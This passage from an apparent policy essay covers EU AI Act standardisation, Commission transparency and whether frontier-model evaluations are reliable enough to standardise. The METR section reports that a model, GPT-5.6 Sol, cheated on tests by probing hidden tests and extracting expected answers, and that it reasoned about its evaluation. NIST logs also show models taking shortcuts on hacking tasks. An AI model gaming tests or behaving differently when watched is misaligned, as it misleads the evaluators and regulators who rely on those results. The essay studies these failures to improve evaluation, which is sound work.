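The Court decided what the Commission must do when someone asks for a standard. It did not order the Commission to put every standard online or rule on whether copyright protects standards. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court also took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Free access to standards is also part of the wider debate on the Commission's proposal for a new standardisation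 regulation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal's publication on behalf of the think tank OpenForum Europe.

The judgment creates a problem for model evaluation. If a cited standard contained 200 hacking tasks, anyone could ask the Commission for them, and the tasks could end up in the next model's training data. A committee could avoid this by keeping the tasks in a separate, confidential document, but then the public could not read the part that most affects whether a model looks dangerous. A possible compromise is to publish the method and retired tasks while an institution outside the industry checks the tasks in use.

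### Who writes the AI standards

The public cannot tell who wrote a standard by reading the finished text. In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Bias Baked In* that 55 per cent of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies.

Outsiders have difficulty counting the committee's members by employer. Even its internal document platform shows only one affiliation for each expert, the national standards body that appointed them. A researcher therefore has to find each person's employer elsewhere and decide how to classify people with more than one role.

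The European Commission later gave a different account, saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The figure comes from a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent out in March 2025, which asked, among other things, which interests members represented. The results are on the same internal platform, which requires a login. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it holds no official statistics.

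Both counts may be roughly right. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultancies together with companies, whereas some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. The group therefore wants consultants to name the clients they represent, since a list of independents does not distinguish a self-employed expert paid by a model provider from one paid by a hospital.

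Even an accurate count would show only part of each side's influence. Companies have no formal vote, but they can gain influence by drafting, because most readers of a 100-page draft can only react to what is already written. Large firms can pay for the time drafting takes more easily than charities can. Working group chairs also have influence, and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the JTC 21 working group responsible for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

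A committee on model evaluation could easily be less balanced than JTC 21, because few people outside model providers, specialist testing firms, universities and government institutes have elicited a frontier model's hacking ability. Many lawyers and trade unionists, by contrast, can contribute to a standard on human oversight.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory first asked the European Commission about secrecy in standard-setting in December 2024. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called transparency a key principle for the standards bodies and said their code of conduct covers it. Under the same code, participants who use information missing from a meeting's official minutes are not to reveal who else took part, or whom those people work for, without prior consent.

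In May 2025, the group formally requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. In July, before the Commission had answered, it complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission replied in August that its digital department did not hold the documents on affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. The group did not ask the Commission to review that answer.

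European Ombudsman Anjinho opened her inquiry in September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that contained 13 questions. She asked how the Commission could say it was not responsible for the content of standards when the *James Elliott* judgment required "detailed monitoring" of the work. She also asked how many members represent industry and whether the public interest requires disclosure of who they are, and she asked to inspect a list of names and affiliations.

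The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it accepts the duty to monitor but leaves the technical content to the standards bodies. It read *Public.Resource.Org* narrowly, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so there can be no overriding public interest in drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that it must withhold preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

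This position is legally tidy but not very satisfactory, because once the Commission cites a standard, it is too late for the public to question who influenced the draft. The public enquiry helps, since anyone can comment on the text, but readers who don't know which company proposed a clause may not know what to look for.

The reply also shows that five of the officials who supervise the AI Act, and a few colleagues elsewhere in the Commission, can log in and read JTC 21's folders. EU law on public access covers documents that an institution holds, and the Commission says that CEN and CENELEC hold these files. Oddly, this means that citizens cannot request from the Commission the files its officials can use to monitor the committee.

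Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the European Commission's own expert groups, including those on conflicts of interest. The Commission objected that such rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems and so deprive the committee of technical expertise. It also said that any disclosure rule would need an assessment of its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

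The European Ombudsman welcomed much of the reply but asked for a meeting about transparency. She wanted to know whether the Commission has legal means to require the standards bodies to be more open while they draft standards.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. Her request concerns the organisations that develop the standards, so she evidently does not accept that their openness is a matter for them alone. She cannot force the Commission to comply, but a refusal would embarrass it.

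The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), dated 2 December, reports that the Commission has cited the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026. It covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems and gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Even on the Commission's narrow reading, the standard is now part of EU law and the public can request it, but the minutes of the meetings that produced it remain confidential.

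The citation of EN 18286 also suggests that, despite the Commission's checklist, it will accept a process standard where the law requires a process, as Article 17 does. A standard on how providers run evaluations may therefore face less resistance than the checklist implies.

### Having the Commission write the rules

The obvious public alternative is common specifications, which the Commission may adopt once a request to the standards bodies has failed. They would be an ordinary legal act that anyone could read for free in the Official Journal. Representatives of the member states would vote on them in a committee, and the Commission would be politically responsible for the result. If the rules favoured one company, Members of the European Parliament could question a commissioner about it, but they have no such power over the chair of a JTC 21 working group.

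The Commission must guarantee a standard's level of protection but may not interfere in its technical content. Common specifications would also avoid this odd division of labour, because Commission officials could rewrite a weak clause themselves.

However, the democratic gain is smaller than it looks. The European Parliament would not vote on the specifications, and the committee's published records normally don't show how each country voted. Technical officials, probably advised by outside experts, would write most of the text. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would then enforce the Commission's own rules and might be slow to admit that they were poor. When a standards body writes the rules, the Commission can at least assess them as an outsider.

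Taking the tests away from standards bodies would also mean losing some of industry's knowledge. The European Commission values standardisation because it reflects the consensus of industry and "societal players". Companies that helped to write a rule are more likely to spot a test that cannot work, and perhaps to apply the rule willingly. For high-risk systems, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was also considering guidance to fill the gaps left by delays.

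Commission guidance would be quicker, but member states need not vote on it and it gives no presumption of conformity. It may be less legitimate than either alternative, because officials can set the practical limits of a duty in a document that nobody outside the Commission approved. The AI Office's interpretations of the Code already raise this problem, although providers can at least contest them in court if the Commission imposes a fine.

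Common specifications would suit some parts of evaluation better than others. Whether the limit should be five, seven or nine tasks is a public choice, which officials could make openly, explaining the two kinds of error. Officials are less well placed to decide how testers should adjust a model's tools or score a partly successful attack. The Commission could set the tolerable error rates and let a technical committee design tests that meet them.

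### Paying for civil society to take part

A less drastic remedy is to keep the standards bodies and pay for representatives of the public to join them. The EU already does this. The European Commission lists average annual grants of about €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, €833,000 to ECOS, which represents environmental groups, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Small Business Standards receives about €1.65 million. The four grants total roughly €4.2 million a year and cover all fields, from toys to lifts, as well as AI.

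The funding has had some effect. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness, which ANEC now co-chairs. ETUC also coordinates a newsletter on AI standards that had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. But ECOS mostly watches the AI work without joining the technical discussions, which suggests that a funded seat doesn't guarantee much influence.

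Money alone doesn't solve the remaining problems. The funded organisations told the Commission's evaluators that long procedures, the governance of standards bodies and a shortage of skills hold them back. They also find participation at national level fragmented. The national bodies cast the votes, so a union representative might win an argument in Brussels and the national bodies could still approve a different text.

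Skills may be the hardest thing for consumer groups to contribute to standards for model evaluation. A consumer expert can see that a toy standard doesn't account for the way toddlers chew, but would need access to a capable model, computing power and probably several weeks to show that a hacking test understates a model's ability. A grant for travel and meeting time would not cover this. A fund that paid independent researchers to try to break a draft test would be more useful, and the committee could be required to answer their findings in public.

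### Public laboratories

Critics who doubt that a committee can represent the public might prefer a public laboratory that runs the tests itself. Article 92 already allows the AI Office to evaluate models, and the Office can draw on the Joint Research Centre. The Act also requires the Commission to designate testing support structures that can give authorities independent technical advice.

Medical tests are an encouraging precedent. Under a 2017 regulation, the Commission designates reference laboratories that check whether the riskiest diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV, perform as their makers claim. The laboratories can get blood samples without the manufacturer's help.

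A testing laboratory can keep its tasks secret and decide how hard to test a model, which removes some of the provider's control over the result. But it can only test the model it receives. Unless a rule requires otherwise, the provider decides what the laboratory sees before release, and for most models it also controls access to the internal settings and the version without safeguards. The AI Office can demand access under Article 92, but only for particular investigations, not as a routine check on every model.

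A public laboratory would not decide how much risk is acceptable either. Its scientists might report that a model solves 14 per cent of the tasks, with a margin of error, but an elected politician or an official with a clear mandate would still have to decide whether that is too much. This separation is useful because the scientists have no reason to adjust the measurement to fit the decision.

### Whether public bodies know enough

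The main objection to all these proposals is that public bodies know less about frontier models than the companies that build them. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications needs "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". It adds that companies can reasonably take part because they are the main users of standards.

The Commission can point to some expertise of its own. In February 2025, it had about a dozen officials review all the draft standards for high-risk systems, and they found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fit together. The review shows that officials can criticise a draft, but it is little evidence that they could write an evaluation of a model's ability to help make a biological weapon.

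A public body writing these tests would still depend on providers for access to models, technical explanations and often staff with recent experience. Critics had complained of industry's privileged access during the drafting of the Code. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) concerns a separate case, in which four civil society organisations alleged a conflict of interest in the appointment of the Commission's Special Envoy for Industrial AI. The allegation is not proof and does not concern model evaluation, but it shows that public appointments can raise similar worries.

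The reply is right about expertise, but it does not show that companies must write the rules. Regulators can take evidence from firms without letting them draft the rules. The Code is a partial example, because independent chairs wrote it and companies commented on the drafts. This also weakens the Commission's claim that conflict-of-interest rules would deprive JTC 21 of its technical knowledge, because providers barred from drafting could still explain, in writing and under their own names, why a clause would fail.

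Having a public body write the tests would require enough qualified people without ties to providers. The Code's exception for firms that cannot find a suitable outside evaluator suggests that there are few such people. If the drafters and the people who check their work come from the same few organisations, a public body may produce a text that is no better informed, and only slightly more independent, than one from CEN and CENELEC.

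## Whether today's evaluations are sound enough to standardise

Evaluation rules written by a standards body or the Commission can be no better than the tests behind them. Toy inspectors can rely on the small parts cylinder because it meets four conditions. Its results are reproducible, and it is a valid stand-in for a small child's throat. Laboratories know its error because they can measure how far their own cylinder departs from the specified size. Its pass mark is linked to harm, because a part that fits inside could choke a small child.

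A standard that sets a pass mark for AI models would need all four, but one that only specifies what providers should record could work with less. Some of the disagreement about whether evaluations are ready to standardise probably arises because people have different kinds of standard in mind.

### Getting the same result twice

Laboratories in other fields use ISO 5725, a series of international standards on the precision of measurements. As *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out, the series separates two sources of variation. A single laboratory that repeats a test gets slightly different readings each time, and the variance of those readings is the repeatability variance. Laboratories also differ from one another on average. The reproducibility variance adds the two together:

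reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

In November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tried a small version of this with AI models in a joint pilot. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, NIST gives final scores of 96.4 per cent for the American institute, 94.8 for the British and 96.2 for Singapore's. Singapore's score was 89.9 before debugging, which cut the standard deviation across the three institutes from about 3.4 points to about 0.9. Most of the original disagreement therefore came from a bug rather than from the model. A provider testing alone would have had no second result to alert it to the bug.

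GSM8K is close to the easiest case, because each question has one correct number. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, the institutes followed the same broad strategy but wrote their prompts differently, and Singapore AISI reports that such decisions changed the results.

Many evaluations of risky behaviour have no single right answer, so evaluators often use a second model as a judge. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a judge that changed its verdict on 16.2 per cent of items when it graded them again, even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. When researchers re-ran an unchanged comparison of two versions of a system on another benchmark from the same group, the measured gap between the versions moved by a median of 14.4 percentage points and by as much as 32.7. A five-point improvement on such a test would therefore be weak evidence that a provider's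 model had become safer.

Some of the noise comes from the companies that host the models, partly because they group requests. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that a host can also change what it runs under the same model name, and that the data an evaluator gets back shows neither effect. An outside evaluator can therefore see that results are unstable but cannot find out why.

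If the AI Office repeats a provider's test six months later and gets a different score, the provider may have misreported its result, the AI Office may have made a mistake, or the host may have changed something in the meantime. A standard could remove part of this doubt fairly cheaply by requiring the provider to keep a frozen copy of the model it tested and give the AI Office access to it.

### A benchmark that failed correct answers

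A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the usual test of programming ability, shows how hard this is to notice. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. The model sees a description of the problem and the existing code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the code then passes tests the model has not seen.

OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 with more care than most benchmarks receive. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and the company kept only those that seemed sound. It then used the benchmark to track progress under the framework that governs its safety decisions.

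OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description does not mention, so many correct fixes failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

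The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that were difficult for a model, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. If the remaining problems are sound, a model that solved all of them would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so most of the apparent room for improvement may have been due to faults in the test.

OpenAI also found an error that makes models look stronger than they are. Every frontier model it examined could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks, so all of them had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. Nobody knows how far the leaked answers offset the effect of overly strict tests, which make models look weaker than they are.

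OpenAI had an interest in retiring a benchmark on which progress had slowed, but it published examples of the faults and of the leaked answers, including some from its own models, so others can check them.

The conditions clause sketched earlier, which requires human specialists to solve 80 per cent of the tasks, might not have caught the problem. Specialists who solved every sound problem could have scored 84 per cent, which would have qualified the benchmark. Checking that each task has a working solution would not have helped either, because the official fix passes the official tests by construction. OpenAI found the faults by paying several engineers to read each problem closely, and a standard meant to ensure valid tests would probably have to require something similar.

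The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It has since found that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken, according to NeuronFeed, an AI news site.

Tests of hacking ability have comparable weaknesses. NIST found cases in its own logs where models looked up published solutions online, or crashed a server with a flood of requests instead of exploiting the flaw the task was meant to test. Counting those attempts as successes would overstate the models' hacking ability.

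### One model, two harnesses

An evaluator also has to decide exactly what the score describes, because a model is tested through surrounding software called a harness. The harness passes it the tasks, carries out its actions and determines what information it retains from one step to the next.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules. The foundation that runs it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI's own products do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting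 that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In the Standard harness, it did worse at low effort than at none, so evaluators cannot assume that a little more effort will always bring out more ability.

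Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent once the company turned on the two memory settings. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

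ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. Under Article 55, the second measurement matters more, because customers and criminals would both use those features. A standard that prescribed a neutral harness to make scores comparable would have understated Astra's best result by 37 points. But if a standard let each provider choose its own harness, scores would depend on how hard the provider tried.

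OpenAI investigated its low ARC-AGI-3 score because the score seemed wrong for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. A company has much less reason to investigate a surprisingly low score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge.

Readers also misread scores when the harness isn't stated. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The news site admits making the same mistake in its own coverage. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes another case, in which a lengthy investigation traced conflicting scores to different harnesses.

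### A limit of 24 hours

Evaluators can use an imprecise test if they know how imprecise it is, but they can know far too little about this, as with one of the best-known measures of AI ability, METR's "50 per cent time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long the model runs.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. For example, it hid code in trial submissions to get information about the secret tests, and in one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore calculated its time horizon in three ways.

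A standard with a hypothetical limit of 24 hours would require a provider to add safeguards to any model whose time horizon exceeds it. The table applies this limit to METR's figures.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Result if the estimate must be under 24 hours | Result if the whole interval must be under 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Passes | Fails |
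| Attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fails | Fails |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Fails | Fails |

The model is the same in every row. A provider could release Sol without further safeguards if it counted cheating as failure, but not if it counted cheating in either of the other ways.

Even the passing result is uncertain, because the 24-hour limit lies well inside the interval from 5 to 40 hours. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the true figure is above the limit. The committee could be stricter and require the whole interval to lie below 24 hours. But the upper end of Sol's interval is about three and a half times the estimate, so a model with similar uncertainty would in effect face a limit of about seven hours on its estimate.

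The committee could also specify the scoring rule, and METR's usual method would be the natural choice. But that method counts each attempt at cheating as a failure, so a model that cheats more gets a lower time horizon and looks less capable. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a provider could change its result by rewriting the prompt.

The alternatives also have faults. Counting cheating as success gives a model credit for days of programming when it has only found the answer. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a limit of 24 hours.

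The intervals reflect the limited data but not the choice of scoring rule, which is why the estimate of 71 hours lies outside the interval of 5 to 40. No interval accounts for models that recognise they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, and METR saw Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. Experts can make such a judgement when one of their instruments fails, but an official who had to apply the 24-hour limit could not. METR's judgement also has limits, because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as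 formal oversight.

METR's estimates were already imprecise before Sol. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A committee could work with a range that wide if the limit were 24 hours, because all of it falls well below the limit. The measurement becomes unreliable when a model's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the collection, which is probably when a regulator would most want an accurate one.

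Chemists and industrial inspectors measure the noise in a test and work out how often a proposed limit would give the wrong verdict before they fix the limit. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* found no case in which anyone had done this before using a language-model evaluation to decide whether something passes.

### From a score to a harm

Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon would not justify a limit of 24 hours rather than 12 or 100. Toxicologists can often set a limit for a chemical because they know how harm increases with the dose. No comparable curve connects a model's score on software tasks with the damage people might do with the model.

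After testing OpenAI's o1 model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their results a partial assessment and said that judging the size and probability of a risk would require considering a range of additional factors. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes human uplift studies, which would come closer to measuring harm.

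The framework by Raza and colleagues includes a cut-off. A model that takes unsafe actions in 20 per cent or more of cases gets the lowest safety rating, whatever its other results. This prevents a good average from hiding a serious weakness. But neither the cut-off nor the rest of the framework has been validated, and an unsafe action could be anything from a careless email to a transfer of stolen money.

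A poorly founded threshold is much easier to defend when it triggers extra scrutiny than when it clears a model. Laws often use thresholds with only a loose connection to harm. The AI Act, for example, presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, although nothing in particular happens at that number. But crossing this threshold only triggers further duties, and a provider can contest the presumption. Wrongly triggering scrutiny creates some unnecessary work, whereas if a threshold wrongly clears a dangerous model, nobody may look again until something goes wrong.

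### Where results have held up

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In July 2025 the institutes' network ran a more ambitious joint exercise on agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two openly available models on hacking tasks. They used Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, with 79 easier ones. All three started from the same set-up, with the same tools and ten attempts per task, and then each varied different settings.

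Most of the changes made little difference. Different prompts had no significant effect on the success rate in the main statistical analysis, and neither did removing a single tool, because the models worked around its absence. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no additional successes. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. These findings give some support to a stopping rule like the one in the conditions clause, because they suggest that extra effort eventually stops improving the score.

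The exercise does not settle the matter, because it covered only two models, neither of them among the most capable, and Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may respond differently. ISO 5725 describes studies in which many laboratories repeat one procedure, but here each institute varied different settings. One model solved 57 per cent of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others, and for the other model the figure was 49 per cent. A search of the logs found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 per cent of one model's failures and 13 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The report's detailed results attribute the harmful effect of high temperature to one model, while its summary attributes it to the other.

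The same exercise tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, using models as judges. The judges often disagreed with human graders. In French, they did so on 10 to 14 per cent of the fraud tasks and 20 to 34 per cent of the tasks on sensitive information. According to UK AISI, the judges were more lenient than humans because they missed nuance and inconsistencies. In a safety test, leniency is a worse error than strictness because it can let unsafe behaviour pass.

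The UK institute also tests successive models on the same cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack and not just solve a puzzle. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these attacks. From this and an earlier test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the institute inferred that recent gains in hacking ability were not confined to one family of models.

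Repeated range tests allow comparisons between models without an agreed pass mark, and they resemble a real attack more closely than a list of questions does. But a single institute runs these ranges, so they provide evidence that results are repeatable, not that other laboratories can reproduce them. How far success in a simulated network carries over to a real one depends on the defenders and on what attackers could already do without the model.

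Evaluators agree most about what to report. The network's guidance covers this in detail, and Canada's innovation department, ISED, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* in a series of posts on good practice to which the AI Office's safety unit has also contributed. Some institutes already report uncertainty in a useful way. When NIST evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, it published 95 per cent intervals and explained that Kimi's was wider than the others because its estimate came from one benchmark with 41 tasks, while the other models were tested on more.

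METR's post on Sol is another example of good reporting. The measurement failed, but METR explained why, showed how much the result depends on how cheating is treated, and said what it relied on instead.

### What a committee could write now

Rules on reporting look ready to standardise. A standard could require every score to come with the number of tasks and attempts, a confidence interval, the harness, the reasoning effort and how cheating was scored. If a reasonable change in the scoring rule would alter the conclusion, the provider could have to report the result under each rule. OpenAI would then have had to give the AI Office all three of METR's figures for Sol, and nobody could have cited the 11.3-hour figure alone.

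Documentation is nearly as mature. The network advises evaluators to label each version of a test and to record the version of the model, the company that hosted it, the exact code, and the logs of both the tested model and any judge. Evaluators can do all this without agreeing on which tests are best. The requirement for a frozen copy of the model would go further than the guidance, but providers could meet it because they control their own models.

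Requirements for recording elicitation are also ready to standardise, but a rule on how much elicitation is enough is not. The network wants evaluators to document every change to the prompts or settings, why they made it and how it affected the score. Under such a requirement, a provider that had tested Astra only in a minimal harness would have had to record that, and the AI Office could have asked why it had not used the memory features in its own products. The standard would not have to specify the right harness, which may change with the next model, as long as the provider's choice was open to challenge.

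Checks on validity are only partly ready to standardise. A committee could already require providers to compare automated judges with human graders on a sample of answers, and to have people read a sample of failed attempts before anyone relies on a low score. Both practices would have exposed faults described above. The committee could not yet say with much confidence how large the samples should be or how much disagreement between automated judges and human graders is tolerable.

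A provider could still keep excellent records of a poor evaluation. Those records would at least help the AI Office show that the evaluation was poor, whereas a pass mark based on the evaluation would make it look adequate.

The evidence needed to set pass marks does not exist yet. Many laboratories would have to run the same test on the same frozen model, so that a committee could estimate the error and see how often a proposed pass mark would give the wrong verdict. Researchers would also need uplift studies or data on real incidents to connect the scores with harm. The institutes' network is the obvious organiser for the laboratory work, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists only three joint exercises published by the network, none after July 2025.

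## Whether standards can be written and revised in time

Reporting rules may be ready to standardise today, but a committee would still need years to turn them into a standard cited in the Official Journal. The only AI standards to have gone through the procedure so far concern high-risk systems, so their history is the best available guide to how long a standard on evaluating general-purpose models would take.

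### From the first request to the first citation

In May 2023, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards, with a deadline of April 2025 for adopting the texts. They missed it by more than a year. In September 2025, JTC 21 still expected its first mature drafts to go out for comment in the last quarter of the year, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national officials. By then the Commission had sent its second request, which moved the deadline to August 2026.

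According to the presentation, progress was slow because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined the committee were new to drafting standards. A committee on model evaluation would probably also lack drafting experience, because most people who know how to elicit a model's hacking ability have never written a standard.

In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, the standards bodies would skip the formal vote. They would address comments from the enquiry in the next version,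 which JTC 21 would start preparing straight after publication.

These measures save time by cutting back the steps meant to establish consensus on a standard. Anyone can still comment in the enquiry, but a real fault they find may remain in the published standard. That might be tolerable in a record-keeping rule, which firms can apply sensibly even if it is clumsily worded, but it would be much worse in a test method, where a known fault could affect every result until the next version.

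The first standard was EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, the procedures a firm uses to control how it develops, documents and maintains its products. The public enquiry on the draft opened in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

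For now, the presumption of conformity from EN 18286 covers only Article 17 of the Act, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything". Article 17 requires procedures, including procedures for testing, so a standard that supports it has little reason to name particular tests. EN 18286 also covers only quality management, one of the ten areas in the Commission's request.

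### Moving the deadline to fit the standards

Most of the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission had not cited any standards by then. The Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original August 2026 date, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

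Without the delay, providers would have had to run a quality management system for about ten weeks before following EN 18286 gave them a presumption of conformity. They would have had to meet the other requirements with no cited standard. The problem also occurs outside AI. *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report in Gândul, describes how new EU requirements often take effect before firms have the technical information they need to meet them.

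Legislators did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. If the Commission requested an evaluation standard and the committee delivered it three years late, the AI Office could still enforce Article 55 and providers could still use the Code. A late standard would therefore do less damage for these models than it did for high-risk systems. The committee would also have less reason to hurry, because no legal date would depend on its work.

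### Years for a standard, months for a test

The Commission's evaluation of the standardisation Regulation, published in July 2025, found that harmonised standards take about six years on average. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025), experts typically spend about three of those years drafting and building consensus. Pouget and Zuhdi also give three years for developing a standard, but a firm has to wait for the whole process, which takes about six.

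CEN-CENELEC puts the average time from request to citation at 6.1 years, based on 2024 data. Of that, 1.2 years came after publication. The standards bodies took 0.3 years to offer a published standard to the Commission, and the Commission took 0.9 years to cite it. The standards bodies used to offer standards in quarterly batches but now offer each one as soon as they publish it. The Commission's average time to cite a standard fell to 0.7 years in 2026.

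EN 18286 went from adoption to citation in about three months, probably partly because the AI Office joined the working groups and assessed drafts against the request as the experts wrote them. That left less to check at the end. EN 18286 was also the first standard under a prominent new law, and the Commission can't give every standard that much attention.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a test can become outdated. It is the hardest part of a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to compare models. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of the tier with 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on this version in September 2026 and then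 solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

The table compares these periods. It includes SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped using because of faulty tests and leaked answers, and the set of tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, which it updated in January 2026. By May, METR was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

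| What | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmonised standard | Commission's request | Citation | 73 |
| Average the Commission now aims for | Commission's request | Citation | 48 |
| EN 18286, whole process | Request, May 2023 | Citation, October 2026 | 41 |
| EN 18286, after the draft was ready | Public enquiry, October 2025 | Citation, October 2026 | 12 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Release, August 2024 | OpenAI abandons it, February 2026 | 18 |
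| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Launch, July 2025 | Saturation, September 2026 | 14 |
| METR's updated task suite | Release, January 2026 | Unreliable for the strongest models, May 2026 | 4 |

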